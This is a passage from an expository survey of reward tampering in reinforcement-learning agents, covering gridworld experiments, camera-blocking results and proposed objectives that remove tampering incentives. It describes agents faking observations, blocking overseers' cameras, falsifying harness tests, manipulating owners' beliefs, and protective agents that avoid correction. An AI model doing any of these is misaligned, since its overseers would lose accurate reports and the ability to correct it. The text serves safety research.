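The robot might also take the photograph down now and then. If every accident gave ten steps' warning, it could look on one step in ten, earn nothing on that step and still collect a reward of 90. The second rocks-and-diamonds grid allows something similar, because trying to add a fifth picture clears the view. An agent might also deal with the dangers before it covers the lens. Sharing a camera is therefore weak protection unless the dangers are frequent and sudden and the agent has no other way to notice them.

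### The tomato-watering experiment

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes an early test of whether learning agents would fake an observation they share with the reward function. The agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at each step. The agent's reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. One tile holds a bucket that the agent can put over its head, which makes every tomato look watered. The researchers also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, that counted the tomatoes that were actually watered.

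The researchers trained two reinforcement learning algorithms that were recent at the time, A2C and Rainbow, with small neural networks. They trained each algorithm 20 times, for a million steps per run, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Episodes lasted at most 100 steps. Both algorithms learned to get a high reward but had poor hidden scores, because they modified their observations instead of watering the tomatoes.

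This experiment showed that ordinary learning agents would blind themselves for reward, given an easy way to do it. It didn't test whether losing their sight could deter them, because nothing in the garden can hurt an agent that can't see. The agent earns the maximum reward for every step it spends in the bucket, whatever happens to the plants. Actually watering the tomatoes can't match that for long. Even an agent that got back to every tomato once every ten steps would, on average, have only about 88% of them watered at any moment.

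Leike and colleagues object to their own test by asking how the agent is supposed to know that the bucket only changes its view and isn't an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters all the tomatoes at once. This is a serious difficulty when the agent and the reward function share a sensor, because the image that earns the reward is also the agent's evidence about the plants. Osei's cleaning robot doesn't face this difficulty, because its own input marks the dirt under the rug.

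Researchers still use these environments. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes both tomato watering and rocks and diamonds among its tests. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a tomato grid with a sprinkler tile in place of the bucket. A faulty reward function gives the agent reward for standing on the sprinkler, but standing there doesn't change what the agent sees. This version therefore tests a badly written reward function, and its results are little evidence about blinding.

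Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the 2017 environments into text and gave them to four language models from 2025, with no further training. These are their average scores for tomato watering:

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

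Çağatan and Zhao consider the gaps for the two GPT models consistent with exploiting the observation channel. The evidence that the models intended this is weak. The prompts gave only the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, not the task or the reward, and a model that moved onto the bucket tile by chance would also produce a gap.

Çağatan and Zhao tested whether vague instructions were the problem by telling one model its goal in a different environment, a boat race. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 that another model reached without being told the goal. They conclude that vague prompts were not the main cause, but the improvement was large, and they did not report the same test for the tomato environment.

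### When learners don't follow their incentives

Metoyer's maze experiment shows that an incentive diagram doesn't predict what a learning agent will do. The agent and the reward function both read the agent's three "needs", so pressing the reset button makes the reading false for both. Metoyer proved that an agent can earn at most 0.75 in total in an episode if it doesn't solve the maze. On every sampled layout, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing the button once or twice and then solving the maze.

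An agent following its incentives would therefore tamper a little and complete the task. In practice, agents with the button solved the main maze in only 2 of 80 training runs, against 71 of 80 without it, and their behaviour stayed close to random. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, they succeeded in every run. The agents without the penalty had failed to learn a strategy that would have earned them more reward. Blindness can't explain this failure, since the button left their view of the maze intact.

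### Blocking someone else's view

In many systems, a person or a separate program judges the agent's work using observations separate from the agent's. The agent can then interfere with the judge's observations without affecting its own.

In Osei's simple cleaning-robot example, a hand-written strategy of covering dirt with rugs got an average sensor count of 24.0 over 20 random layouts, against 23.9 for a hand-written strategy of honest cleaning. The honest strategy delivered 3.6 of the four pieces of dirt to the bin, and the other delivered none. Tampering can be attractive even when it barely raises the sensor count, because covering dirt takes one action and delivering it takes many. Osei notes that random exploration finds the rug far more easily.

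Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied a case in which tampering takes planning. In their Camera Dropbox grid, an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it records a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, the episode continues and the agent can score twice. A second box is worth 100 steps of penalties, and episodes last at most 50 steps, according to Heath (2026) in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. An agent that has time to block the camera and score twice therefore always earns more by doing so. Heath reanalysed the data that Farquhar's team released and found that agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and did the job as intended in 7.7%.

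Farquhar and colleagues found that agents that optimised over longer horizons were more likely to block the camera, which takes effort first and brings reward later. In the shared-camera example above, looking further ahead makes the robot less likely to tamper, because covering its own lens brings reward at once but leaves it worse off later. Shortening an agent's horizon could therefore prevent it from blocking an overseer's camera but encourage it to cover its own lens. Their proposed method may avoid this, because it combines a short horizon with advice from an overseer who looks further ahead and could object to a covered lens. They did not test it on an agent that can blind itself.

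*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) covers the most extreme separate-sensor case. The agent sees the complete state of the world at every step, while a human evaluator, who may lack the time to review everything, judges it from a partial observation. Citing earlier work by Lang and colleagues, the paper notes that an agent can exploit this difference to get a higher score without serving the true objective. The agent can do this without giving up any of its own information.

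An agent may interfere with another's view for reasons other than getting undeserved reward. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) considers an AI assistant with exactly the same goals as the human it helps. The paper defines an action as interfering if some other action would have the same effect on the world and on immediate reward but leave the human better informed. It proves that even an ideal assistant must sometimes interfere. For example, the assistant may know something the human doesn't and be able to communicate it only through what it hides. If the human makes more mistakes when given more information, the assistant may also have reason to withhold some to simplify the choice.

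Such an assistant keeps its own view, but because it shares the human's reward, interference can still reduce that reward by depriving the human of information needed for a good decision. Emmons and colleagues found in their experimental model that interference conveyed the assistant's private knowledge but destroyed other useful information, and that the incentive to interfere grew with the amount of private knowledge. An agent whose only goal is a high score from its overseer does not share the loss when the overseer makes a worse decision.

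When a self-improving agent deceives its evaluators, it may also mislead later versions of itself. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines systems that repeatedly rewrite their own harness, the software that surrounds and runs an AI model. Later versions inherit the changes, so tampering with a measurement can persist and compound. An agent that falsifies a test result may know the true result, but if later versions use the falsified test to decide which changes to keep, they will rely on false information. The test then works like a shared sensor, except that the version that tampers with it gets the reward and later versions lose the information.

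## Objectives that remove one kind of tampering or the other

A planning agent has a reason to corrupt part of its reward process only if doing so raises the score it uses to compare plans. Designers can therefore remove that reason by changing what the agent scores, even if they cannot keep it away from the camera or the program. The known methods protect different parts of the process, and some protect the reward function but still leave the agent a reason to corrupt its own perception.

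### Scoring the future with today's reward function

A standard agent adds up the rewards it expects to receive. If it expects to have a different reward function tomorrow, it counts tomorrow's rewards by that function. Write θₜ for the settings of the reward function in force at step *t*. At step *k*, the standard agent maximises the sum, over all later steps, of

R(*s*ₜ; θₜ)

A *current-reward-function agent* maximises the sum of

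R(*s*ₜ; θₖ)

It predicts the same futures but scores them all with the function it has at step *k*, when it makes the choice.

Suppose the household robot earns ten points minus one for each dirty patch on the floor, and the floor has six. The robot considers editing the reward program so that any room earns ten. For a standard agent, this is as good as cleaning and less work. A current-reward-function agent runs the unedited program on the room it predicts, which still has six dirty patches, so the plan scores four, while cleaning scores ten. Writing a ten into the reward's memory cell doesn't help either, because the agent doesn't consult that cell when it compares plans. The agent also can't use an edited program to compare them, since any edit would take effect only after the choice.

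Schmidhuber (2003) arrived at this idea in *Gödel Machines* while designing a hypothetical program that can rewrite any of its own code, including the utility function that defines its goal. The program makes a change only after proving that the change is useful by the standard of its current utility function, even when the change would replace that function. Everitt and colleagues think Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem of reward function tampering, and they list Daniel Dewey among those who later discussed the same remedy.

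How much the remedy rules out depends on what the old function measures. The robot in the example has no reason to edit its program because the program scores the room itself. In Schmidhuber's paper, however, a typical utility function is the expected sum of the machine's reward inputs, and a machine that keeps this function can still gain by seizing the channel that delivers them. The paper also mentions "uninteresting" environments in which a machine gets the most reward by becoming dumb. If the task is to trigger a pleasure centre as fast as possible for ever, the machine may keep that goal but delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs, and so lose most of its other abilities.

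### Protecting the function or ignoring changes to it

The new design runs into a difficulty when people need to correct a reward function. Suppose the scoring program wrongly counts toys as dirt, so the robot throws them away, and the owner plans to fix this at noon. At eleven o'clock, the robot plans its afternoon using its current function, so it plans to throw away any toys on the floor. At one, it will use the corrected function and leave them there. Everitt and colleagues call this conflict between plan and action time-inconsistency and describe two ways for an agent to deal with it.

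A *protective* agent ("TI-considering" in their terms) predicts that its later actions will follow whatever function is then in force. That gives it an indirect way to influence the score:

A₁ → θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

Here R₃ is the score that today's function gives to the later state. The robot can make sure it keeps throwing toys away all afternoon by avoiding its owner at noon. It has no reason to rewrite its reward function, but it has a reason to stop anyone else from correcting the function, and preventing that correction is also tampering.

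An *indifferent* agent ("TI-ignoring") plans as if it will keep using today's function whatever happens. It would gain nothing by avoiding the owner, so it carries on with its work, and after noon it follows the corrected function. Everitt and colleagues adapted this design from work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt. In their rocks-and-diamonds grid, the protective agent avoids the user and gathers rocks, while the indifferent agent gathers diamonds as intended.

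Whether a protective or an indifferent agent is better depends on what the designers fear most. A protective agent guards its reward function against accidents, intruders and its owner, while an indifferent agent has no reason to guard it against any of them. The indifferent agent also plans on a false assumption about its own future, so it might spend the morning carrying toys to the bin and the afternoon carrying them back. Some learning algorithms that do not plan explicitly may also be naturally protective or indifferent.

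The argument that neither agent will rewrite its reward function holds only if the function is private, meaning that nothing in the world reacts to it directly. If other agents can read it, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. The reward must also depend only on the state of the world, not on which function will be in force. For protective agents, the function must also carry no information about the world, because otherwise the agent might alter it to learn from the user's reaction. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions may not fully hold in practice.

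### Why the agent may still fake the inputs

So far the reward function has read the state of the room directly. A real one reads observations, so the robot has to predict how today's program would score tomorrow's camera image. If the robot tapes a photograph of a clean floor over the lens, today's program will give the image a ten, so the robot can get full marks without touching the program. A robot that protects its current program would even have a reason to stop its owner from installing a version that can spot photographs.

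This fix protects only the reward function, so it can make blinding more likely. Suppose a standard robot shares a single camera with its reward function. It can cheat by editing the reward function's program, which leaves its sight intact, or by covering the lens with a photograph, which blinds it. If it has any further use for its sight, it should edit the program. A robot that optimizes its current reward function gains nothing from editing the program, so the photograph is its only way to cheat.

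One response is to base the reward on the agent's actions as well as the camera image. A robot would then get no reward for an image of a clean floor if it had just raised its arm to the lens. Everitt and colleagues show that a reward function of this kind can always prevent input tampering if some fixed way of behaving reliably does the task, by rewarding the agent only while it behaves in exactly that way. They concede that it would usually be easier to program the behaviour directly. This approach also does not protect the reward function itself, because once the agent has replaced the function, the original no longer determines the reward.

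### Scoring the world the agent infers

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that the agent should work out what is happening in the world and then score that. The agent first uses its history *h* of actions and observations to find the most probable model of its environment, *q*. It then averages over the hidden events *z* that might have taken place according to the model:

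*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*_q(*h*, *z*)

For the robot, one possible *z* is that the floor has been dirty since Tuesday, and another is that somebody cleaned it this morning. The utility function scores each possibility, and each score counts in proportion to that possibility's probability.

The history has to include actions because the agent needs to learn which of them change the room and which change only the camera's image. Once the robot has learned that a photograph over the lens does nothing to the floor, taping one up does not raise the probability it assigns to the floor being clean. Hibbard compares this to watching a film, where viewers see false information but know it is make-believe and don't revise their beliefs about the real world.

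In the simpler of Hibbard's two worked examples, a coin toss sets the position of a hidden switch every four steps. At each step, the agent guesses the switch's next position and scores 1 if the guess is right. A display shows the agent the switch's position, but the agent can override the display to show anything. During training, the agent learns that the switch and the display are separate, because the true position reappears whenever it stops overriding the display.

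If the agent watches the display, it can be sure of three guesses in every four, and the remaining one is a coin toss:

(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

If the agent keeps the override on, it loses track of the switch and every guess is worth 0.5, so it has a reason to leave the display alone. An agent scored on matching the display would tamper with it, because it could guess "on", make the display show "on" and score 1 every time.

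Model-based utility removes the agent's reason to create a false picture, but it gives the agent a reason to keep observing only while there is something useful to find out. In the example, the agent needs to see the switch only once after each toss, so it could override the display for the other three steps and still average 0.875. Hibbard notes an extreme case, in which the world is deterministic and the agent already has an accurate model. Its utility function then gives it no reason to continue observing.

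Hibbard argues from two examples and does not prove the result for a broad class of agents. The approach also requires designers to describe the goal before they know what the agent's model will look like. A utility function might equal 1 when John Smith is healthy, but the agent must find something in its learned model that corresponds to John Smith and his health. If nothing matches the description, the agent fails or keeps searching.

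In a later note, Hibbard concedes that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent with a bad one would fail in simpler ways first, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. By analogy, Hibbard avoids methamphetamine because it would change what Hibbard cares about, and a future without concern for health or family looks bad by present standards. This is a good argument, but it is the current-reward-function argument, since it judges a change in motives by present motives. It would apply equally to a drug that left the user's perception clear.

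Model-based utility addresses the separate danger that an agent will have a false picture of the world, so an agent needs both protections. The 2012 paper includes a separate proof that an agent will not rewrite its own utility function. The proof assumes that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program and that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. Hibbard points out that the proof also applies to other kinds of agent.

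### A goal about the world can still reward a rigged sensor

Everitt and Hutter argue for scoring the world with a short theorem. They divide the state of the world into the *inner state*, *š*, which is everything except the condition of the reward sensor, and *d*, which is what the sensor does to a correct reward before the agent receives it. An intact sensor passes the reward on unchanged, but one that has been tampered with might turn every reward into a 1.

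Suppose the utility function depends only on the inner state, so that *u*(*š*, *d*) = *u*(*š*) for any condition of the sensor. Writing B for the agent's beliefs about what its actions will do, the value of an action *a* is then

V(*a*) = Σ B(*š*, *d* | *a*) × *u*(*š*) = Σ B(*š* | *a*) × *u*(*š*)

The sensor's condition drops out of the sum, so the agent cannot raise a plan's value by adding tampering to it. In the theorem, *d* alters only the reward, but the same step would work if *d* also altered images, because it requires only that the utility function ignore *d*.

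The condition on the utility function is essential. Everitt and Hutter show this with the utility function

*u*(*š*, *d*) = *d*(*u*′(*š*))

Here *u*′ gives the correct reward, such as −1 for losing at chess, and *d* is what the sensor does to it. If the sensor turns everything into a 1, a lost game has a utility of 1. This utility function does score the state of the world, because the sensor is part of the world. An agent that maximises this function can know that it has lost and that its sensor is rigged, and still count the result as a complete success.

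Scoring the world instead of the observation is therefore not enough, because the measuring equipment is part of the world. If somebody tapes a photograph of a clean floor to the lens of the scoring camera, it is still true that the camera is sending an image of a clean floor. The utility function has to ignore the measuring equipment, so designers must know which parts of the agent's model represent it.

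Everitt and Hutter also prove a version with a looser condition. If the sensor's condition can change the utility of any inner state by at most a small amount ε, then an agent will sacrifice at most ε of real success to tamper. Scoring every small region of the world in the same way and adding up the results might come close to this, because a rigged sensor would affect only a few of the many terms. This would suit a goal such as making people happy wherever they are, but not one that depends on a single chessboard.

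### Corrupting the evidence about the goal

Writing a utility function in terms of the agent's model may be very hard if the model is a neural network that nobody can interpret. *Value learning* avoids this difficulty. The agent starts with a set of candidate utility functions and uses evidence to work out which one people intend. But this allows a new kind of tampering, in which the agent can know exactly what is going on in the world and still falsify the evidence about what it is supposed to do. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, set out the conditions under which some value-learning agents have this problem and gave an example of an agent that avoids it.

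Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with a chess program that learns its goal from its rewards, which can be −1, 0 or 1. The program can bring about either a neutral position or a loss, and it is considering two utility functions:

| Candidate | Probability | Neutral position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true function | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| The false function | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The program can also jam its reward sensor at 1 and lose on purpose. The true reward function predicts −1 for a loss, so a reward of 1 appears to rule that function out, and the program becomes certain of the false function, which values a loss at 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under either function, so the program chooses to jam the sensor and lose.

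The program perceives the board correctly throughout, but it gets its goal wrong because its two sets of beliefs conflict. It predicts what will happen using B, which accounts for the jammed sensor, but it interprets rewards using C, which treats every reward as genuine.

Everitt and Hutter prove that a value learner of this kind behaves exactly like an ordinary reward maximiser. After it receives a reward *r* in state *s*, it keeps only the candidate utility functions for which *u*(*s*) = *r*. Its estimate of how good the state is therefore equals the reward it received, whether or not that reward was genuine.

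Their solution is to limit which actions the agent may consider. In every state an action could lead to, B and C must give each possible reward the same probability:

B(*r* | *s*) = C(*r* | *s*)

Losing with a jammed sensor fails this test. B says that a reward of 1 is certain, while C gives it a probability of only 1/3. Among the actions that pass, the program values an honest loss at

2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3

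The neutral position is still worth 0, so the program now tries not to lose.

The test ensures that the agent cannot expect an action to shift its beliefs about its goal in any particular direction. Everitt and Hutter adapted it from Armstrong's principle of conservation of expected ethics. They compare it to looking in a fridge, where seeing milk should make someone more confident that there is milk inside, but deciding to look should not. The chess program's trick is like opening the fridge while holding up a picture of milk.

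The test allows some tampering. Both functions predict a reward of 0 in the neutral position, so a sensor jammed at 0 passes. The agent would gain nothing from jamming it but might do so by accident. Everitt and Hutter say that after a loss, the test would also allow jamming the sensor at 0 or making it swap 1 and −1. But with candidate probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, their own definition rules out both. This discrepancy does not affect the comparison of −1/3 with 0.

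A more serious problem arises if the candidate functions include "whatever reward I receive". This function agrees with every reward, genuine or faked, so no reward can be evidence against it. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such functions might have too low a prior probability to matter, but leave the question open.

A small simulation also tested the idea with five situations, four sensor conditions and ten candidate utility functions. The reward maximiser always chose the sensor condition that reported the highest reward. Under most settings, the constrained learner had only honest actions to choose from. It worked out its starting beliefs about utility from two states that the researchers had told it were honest. These results confirm the calculations, but the theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward. It is also still unclear how to build matching sets of beliefs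 for a realistic agent.

An agent with one consistent set of beliefs would not need the constraint, because it would know that a reward from a jammed sensor is not evidence about its goal. Everitt and Hutter considered such an agent but feared that designers would find it too hard to specify how tampering distorts the reward. In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues describe a similar design called direct learning. The agent treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and people's feedback as evidence about it, so its only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative.

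As Everitt and Hutter feared, direct learning is difficult because designers have to tell the agent how feedback depends on what people want. The agent can't check this from experience because it never observes the intended reward. If the designers get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Even a correctly designed agent might seek more information in unwelcome ways, such as forcefully interrogating its user.

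The agent can instead maximise the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed some harmless policy, such as going to the owner and waiting. Its actual behaviour can't change that function. However, the agent may ignore a real correction that people would not have made under the harmless policy.

### When the agent's beliefs determine its reward

Suppose the robot applies today's reward function to its beliefs about the room instead of to the camera image, which is how Everitt and colleagues adapt Hibbard's proposal to reinforcement learning. If those beliefs take account of the photograph, the remaining target for tampering is the beliefs themselves, as Majha and colleagues pointed out.

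A belief state is often a list of numbers whose meaning depends on the world model that produces them. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the robot's reward is ten times the first number, which is currently the probability that the room is clean. If the robot is 90% sure that the room is dirty, its belief state is (0.1, 0.9) and its reward is 1. If it changes its model to list "dirty" first, the belief state becomes (0.9, 0.1) and the reward rises to 9, although neither the room nor the robot's knowledge of it has changed.

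This kind of belief tampering leaves the robot's perception intact. The robot can plan with the new order and still know that the room is dirty, and only the reward function misreads the list. The robot could earn the same reward of 9 by keeping the old order and making itself 90% sure that the room is clean, but that would blind it. As with the delusion box, the immediate reward gives the robot no reason to prefer the method that preserves its knowledge.

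The remedy is to have the agent score each plan by using its current world model to interpret the observations the plan would lead to. Under that model, those observations would still indicate that the room is dirty, so neither reordering the list nor overwriting the beliefs raises the score.

Protective and indifferent agents differ in how they treat changes to their world model, just as they do with changes to their reward function. A protective agent predicts that a new world model would lead it to act differently later, so it may have a reason to preserve its current one. It could resist further training, even training meant to make the model more accurate. Everitt and colleagues point out that it could also accept a new model if somebody adjusted the reward function to match.

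An indifferent agent plans as if it would always use its current model, and has no reason to alter or preserve that model. Both results assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the model is private. Designers must also make sure that the indifferent agent doesn't expect to learn anything about the world from changes to its model.

Even so, the reward function has to interpret the beliefs correctly, or the agent can earn reward by getting into a belief state that the function misinterprets. The beliefs must also contain the relevant information. A model can learn to predict observations without tracking the dirt behind the sofa if no observation could ever reveal it.

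A reward function can also encourage an agent to avoid the truth without any change to its model. Suppose the robot has vacuumed, is 90% sure that the room is clean and can check by looking. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any agent that updates its beliefs correctly:

| Reward function | Expected reward without looking | Expected reward after looking |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the probability that the room is clean | 9 | 9 |
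| Ten if that probability is at least 0.8, otherwise nothing | 10 | 9 |
| Ten if that probability is at least 0.95, otherwise nothing | 0 | 9 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the robot already earns the full reward and can only lose reward by checking, so it has a reason not to check. It has to check if the threshold is raised to 0.95. Everitt and colleagues note that a reward function can encourage an agent to make its progress visible by giving reward only when the task is clearly complete. As the example shows, a function that accepts weaker evidence may reward the agent for remaining ignorant.

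### Changing what people believe

"Belief tampering" can also mean tampering with the beliefs of the people who supply the feedback. In Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, what people want is fixed. If an agent can change what people want, by argument or by controlling what they see, some of the earlier fixes no longer remove every incentive to tamper.

A protective robot could avoid correction by persuading its owner that the toys are rubbish. A direct learner might have a reason to go further and change what its owner wants, because its reward depends on what people want and an owner who has come to like a dirty floor is easy to satisfy. An indifferent agent would gain nothing from persuasion, and neither would an agent that maximises the reward function people would have given it under a harmless policy. But the second agent would need a good model of how people's views change, and it may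 be impossible to train that model without exposing somebody to manipulation. Designers could also use each round of feedback to train a new agent, so that an agent never benefits from changing anyone's mind.

This argument is a good reason not to regard the fixes as complete, but it doesn't show that they leave an agent with a reason to falsify its *own* beliefs. A robot that misleads its owner does better if it knows the truth, so misleading the owner is closer to blocking an overseer's camera than to entering a delusion box. The argument also relies on paths in causal diagrams, which show only that an incentive is possible.

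### What each objective leaves open

Everitt and colleagues combine several of these fixes in an indifferent agent that scores the future by applying its current reward function to beliefs from its current world model. Under their assumptions, the agent has no incentive to tamper with its reward function, its inputs or its beliefs. Designers would still have to write a good reward function, and Everitt and colleagues leave developing and testing a practical algorithm to future work.

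The table lists the incentives that remain under each objective if its assumptions hold. "Not modelled" means the analysis does not cover that target.

| What the agent maximises | Reward signal | Reward function | Inputs to the reward function | Its own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward it receives | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the reward function reads them |
| Today's reward function applied to observations, protective agent | No | To block corrections | Yes | No |
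| Today's reward function applied to observations, indifferent agent | No | No | Yes | No |
| Utility of the inferred world, ignoring the sensors | No | No, if nothing else can alter it | No | Yes, if it scores the future with a model it can rewrite |
| A learned utility function, with any action allowed | Yes, as evidence about the goal | Yes, through that evidence | Not modelled | Not modelled |
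| A learned utility function, with only consistent actions allowed | No | No | Not modelled | Not modelled |
| Today's reward function applied to beliefs from today's model, protective agent | No | To block corrections | No, if the function reads beliefs correctly | To preserve the model |
| Today's reward function applied to beliefs from today's model, indifferent agent | No | No | No, if the function reads beliefs correctly | No |

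## How training produces tampering and what it does to the world model

The designs in the last section assume a planner that follows a stated objective. Most working systems instead get their behaviour from training, in which an algorithm adjusts a neural network so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more common. Nobody writes down what the finished network will pursue. Whether it tampers depends on which actions it happened to try and which of them the algorithm credited for the reward. Training that continues after the tampering can also change what the network knows.

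### Stumbling on tampering and foreseeing it

A *model-free* learner has no part that predicts what its actions will do. The household robot must first tape a photograph over its lens by accident and receive a reward for it before training can strengthen the behavior. A robot choosing at random among four actions completes a particular five-step sequence once in 1,024 attempts on average, and a particular 15-step sequence about once in a billion.

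*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) discusses what makes such accidents more likely. One factor is how much a single action can do. A robot that chooses among instructions such as "tidy the shelf" might knock a camera over with one choice, while a robot that chooses individual motor movements would need a long sequence of choices to do the same. Another factor is how closely the feedback mechanism is tied to the task. An assistant that has to talk to the person who rates it can easily influence the ratings without trying to.

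A *model-based* learner trains a world model and plans with it, so it can predict the effects of tampering it has never tried. The robot may have learned from ordinary work that reward follows images of a clean floor, and that an object held near the lens fills the image. From these facts, it could predict that holding a photograph of a clean floor near the lens would bring reward.

The camera-blocking grid of Farquhar and colleagues illustrates both routes. They mostly used value iteration, which calculates the best action in every position from the full rules of the grid, so their agent found the trick without trial and error. They also trained a small neural network by trial and error, and it learned the same trick. This took about a million steps, according to Heath, so a lack of foresight only delays tampering in a small grid.

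Unlike the ideal planners, a trained planner can't query the reward function about an imaginary room, so it has to generalise from the rewards it has received. "The floor is clean" and "the image shows a clean floor" predict those rewards equally well until something comes between the camera and the floor. Whether the robot wants the photograph in front of its camera depends on which of the two it has learned to value.

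### Whether a trained agent wants reward

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it without becoming the agent's goal. Someone enjoying a lollipop has been thinking about the lollipop, not about the brain's reward system, and so comes to want lollipops. A robot that learned this way might come to care about floors, and would then have no reason to blind itself.

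Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, has suggested more narrowly that an AI may be unlikely to seize the reward number itself in practice, because its network would have to learn to value the particular transistors that store it. This argument doesn't cover taping up a camera, which doesn't require valuing transistors. Hubinger also doubted Turner's explanation, which he took to assume that the brain is bad at working out which high-level goals produced an action. He guessed that advanced AI would be better at this. Turner denied assuming this about the brain. The disagreement matters because an algorithm that accurately credits broad strategies would favour "aim for reward" whenever that strategy earned even slightly more reward than the others.

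In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes divides a model-based agent into a planner with desires (learned estimates of how rewarding things are) and a simple rule that edits those desires whenever the reward differs from the prediction. The rule works without any understanding of the world, so it gives credit to whatever the planner was thinking about at the time, which will sometimes include the reward signal. Byrnes therefore thinks the planner may develop what he calls a weak wireheading drive, wanting reward other things being equal, but he doesn't expect it to want only reward.

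The order in which the agent learns also matters. Suppose the robot has learned that a clean floor is worth ten points, and later notices that a memory cell holds a ten whenever the floor is clean. The reward already matches the prediction, so the error is 10 − 10 = 0, the rule changes nothing, and the memory cell gains no value of its own. Byrnes calls this "Finders Keepers".

This protection lasts only while the old prediction holds. If a picture falls across the lens when the floor is filthy, the robot may expect four points and receive ten. The rule then assigns credit for the six extra points, and the picture is an obvious candidate to receive it.

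The kind of tampering depends partly on what the agent learns to credit for its reward. Byrnes suggests that learning may favour simple functions of sensory input over abstract ideas. A robot that values a certain look in its camera image could put a photograph in front of the camera, which would blind it if it had no other camera. If it instead valued the number in the memory cell, it could overwrite that number and still see.

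One reply to the post offers a way to reconcile these views with the theory of ideal agents. According to the reply, arguments that assume an agent maximises future reward may not apply directly to trained agents, but they can apply to planners designed to maximise it.

What an agent learns to avoid depends on its training algorithm as well as its reward. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analysed agents whose chosen actions are sometimes replaced, for instance by a supervisor. Evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by the total reward they earn, give the agent an incentive to avoid the replacements in any way that works. With the same reward, a Q-learning agent learns to ignore them, because Q-learning estimates the value of each action as if the agent could always take the best action next. Ignoring replacements is useful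 if they are safety overrides, but harmful if they are caused by a damaged arm, because the agent won't learn to protect its arm.

### What constant reward does to a learner

Successful tampering often fixes the reward at its maximum. What further training does then depends on which part of the agent it is training.

The part that chooses actions, the *policy*, learns from *advantages*. The advantage of an action *a* in a state *s* is

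A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

Here Q is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes the action, and V is what it can expect from its usual behaviour. Suppose the robot gets ten points at every step whatever it does, and counts each later step at 90% of the one before. Then V = 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100, and for every action Q = 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100. Vacuuming, spinning and standing still all have an advantage of zero, so training doesn't favour any of them. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* that a learner likewise gets no information from human feedback that is always overwritten with a constant.

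The policy may still change after tampering, because the agent's estimate of V takes time to adjust. If the robot was earning four points per step, its estimate starts at 40, and its first step after tampering, which earns 10 points, exceeds that estimate by 10 + 0.9 × 40 − 40 = 6. Training then reinforces whatever the robot was doing, whether or not it was useful. Once the estimate has adjusted, random errors may still change the policy, but training no longer favors cleaning well.

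The reward also has to be constant for *every* action. If the photograph falls down unless the robot presses on the tape, pressing the tape has a positive advantage, and the robot will get better at it. Training can keep improving the skills that maintain the tampering after it stops improving the skills the designers wanted.

A world model that learns by predicting observations doesn't need reward. It compares the image it predicted with the image it received and adjusts itself to reduce the difference. If the robot has only overwritten its reward number, its camera still works and its model can still learn, for instance, that someone has moved the sofa. It may learn less, because a robot with no reason to go anywhere sees less of the house.

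If the robot has covered its lens with a photograph of a clean floor, the model learns to predict that photograph. Its prediction error falls almost to zero, so anyone monitoring only that error would think the model was doing very well. But in the new data, the floor looks clean whether or not the robot vacuums. Training on this data can overwrite what the model knew about cleaning, unless it also trains on old observations or keeps track of when the lens is covered.

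Some world models learn mainly through reward. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes MuZero, a game-playing system whose model doesn't try to reconstruct observations. It learns only what it needs to predict quantities such as reward and value. Suppose a network of this type predicts the robot's reward as

10 + *w* × *n*

where *n* is the network's own count of dirty patches and *w* starts at −1. After tampering, the correct prediction is ten in every room. In a room with six dirty patches the network predicts four, and training closes the gap by moving *w* towards zero. Once *w* reaches zero, the count no longer affects the prediction, so training no longer corrects the layers that produce it. Those layers may lose the ability to count dirt as the network shrinks unused weights or puts them to other uses.

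Tampering that leaves the camera intact could therefore still make an agent lose its knowledge of the world, if training continues and only reward had kept the relevant features in place. The loss of the policy's training signal follows from the algebra, but the decay of features is a prediction. Uesato and colleagues, who ran the most relevant experiments on tampering, measured how often trained agents tampered and how well they did the task, but not what their networks could still represent.

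### Earning imaginary reward from a faulty world model

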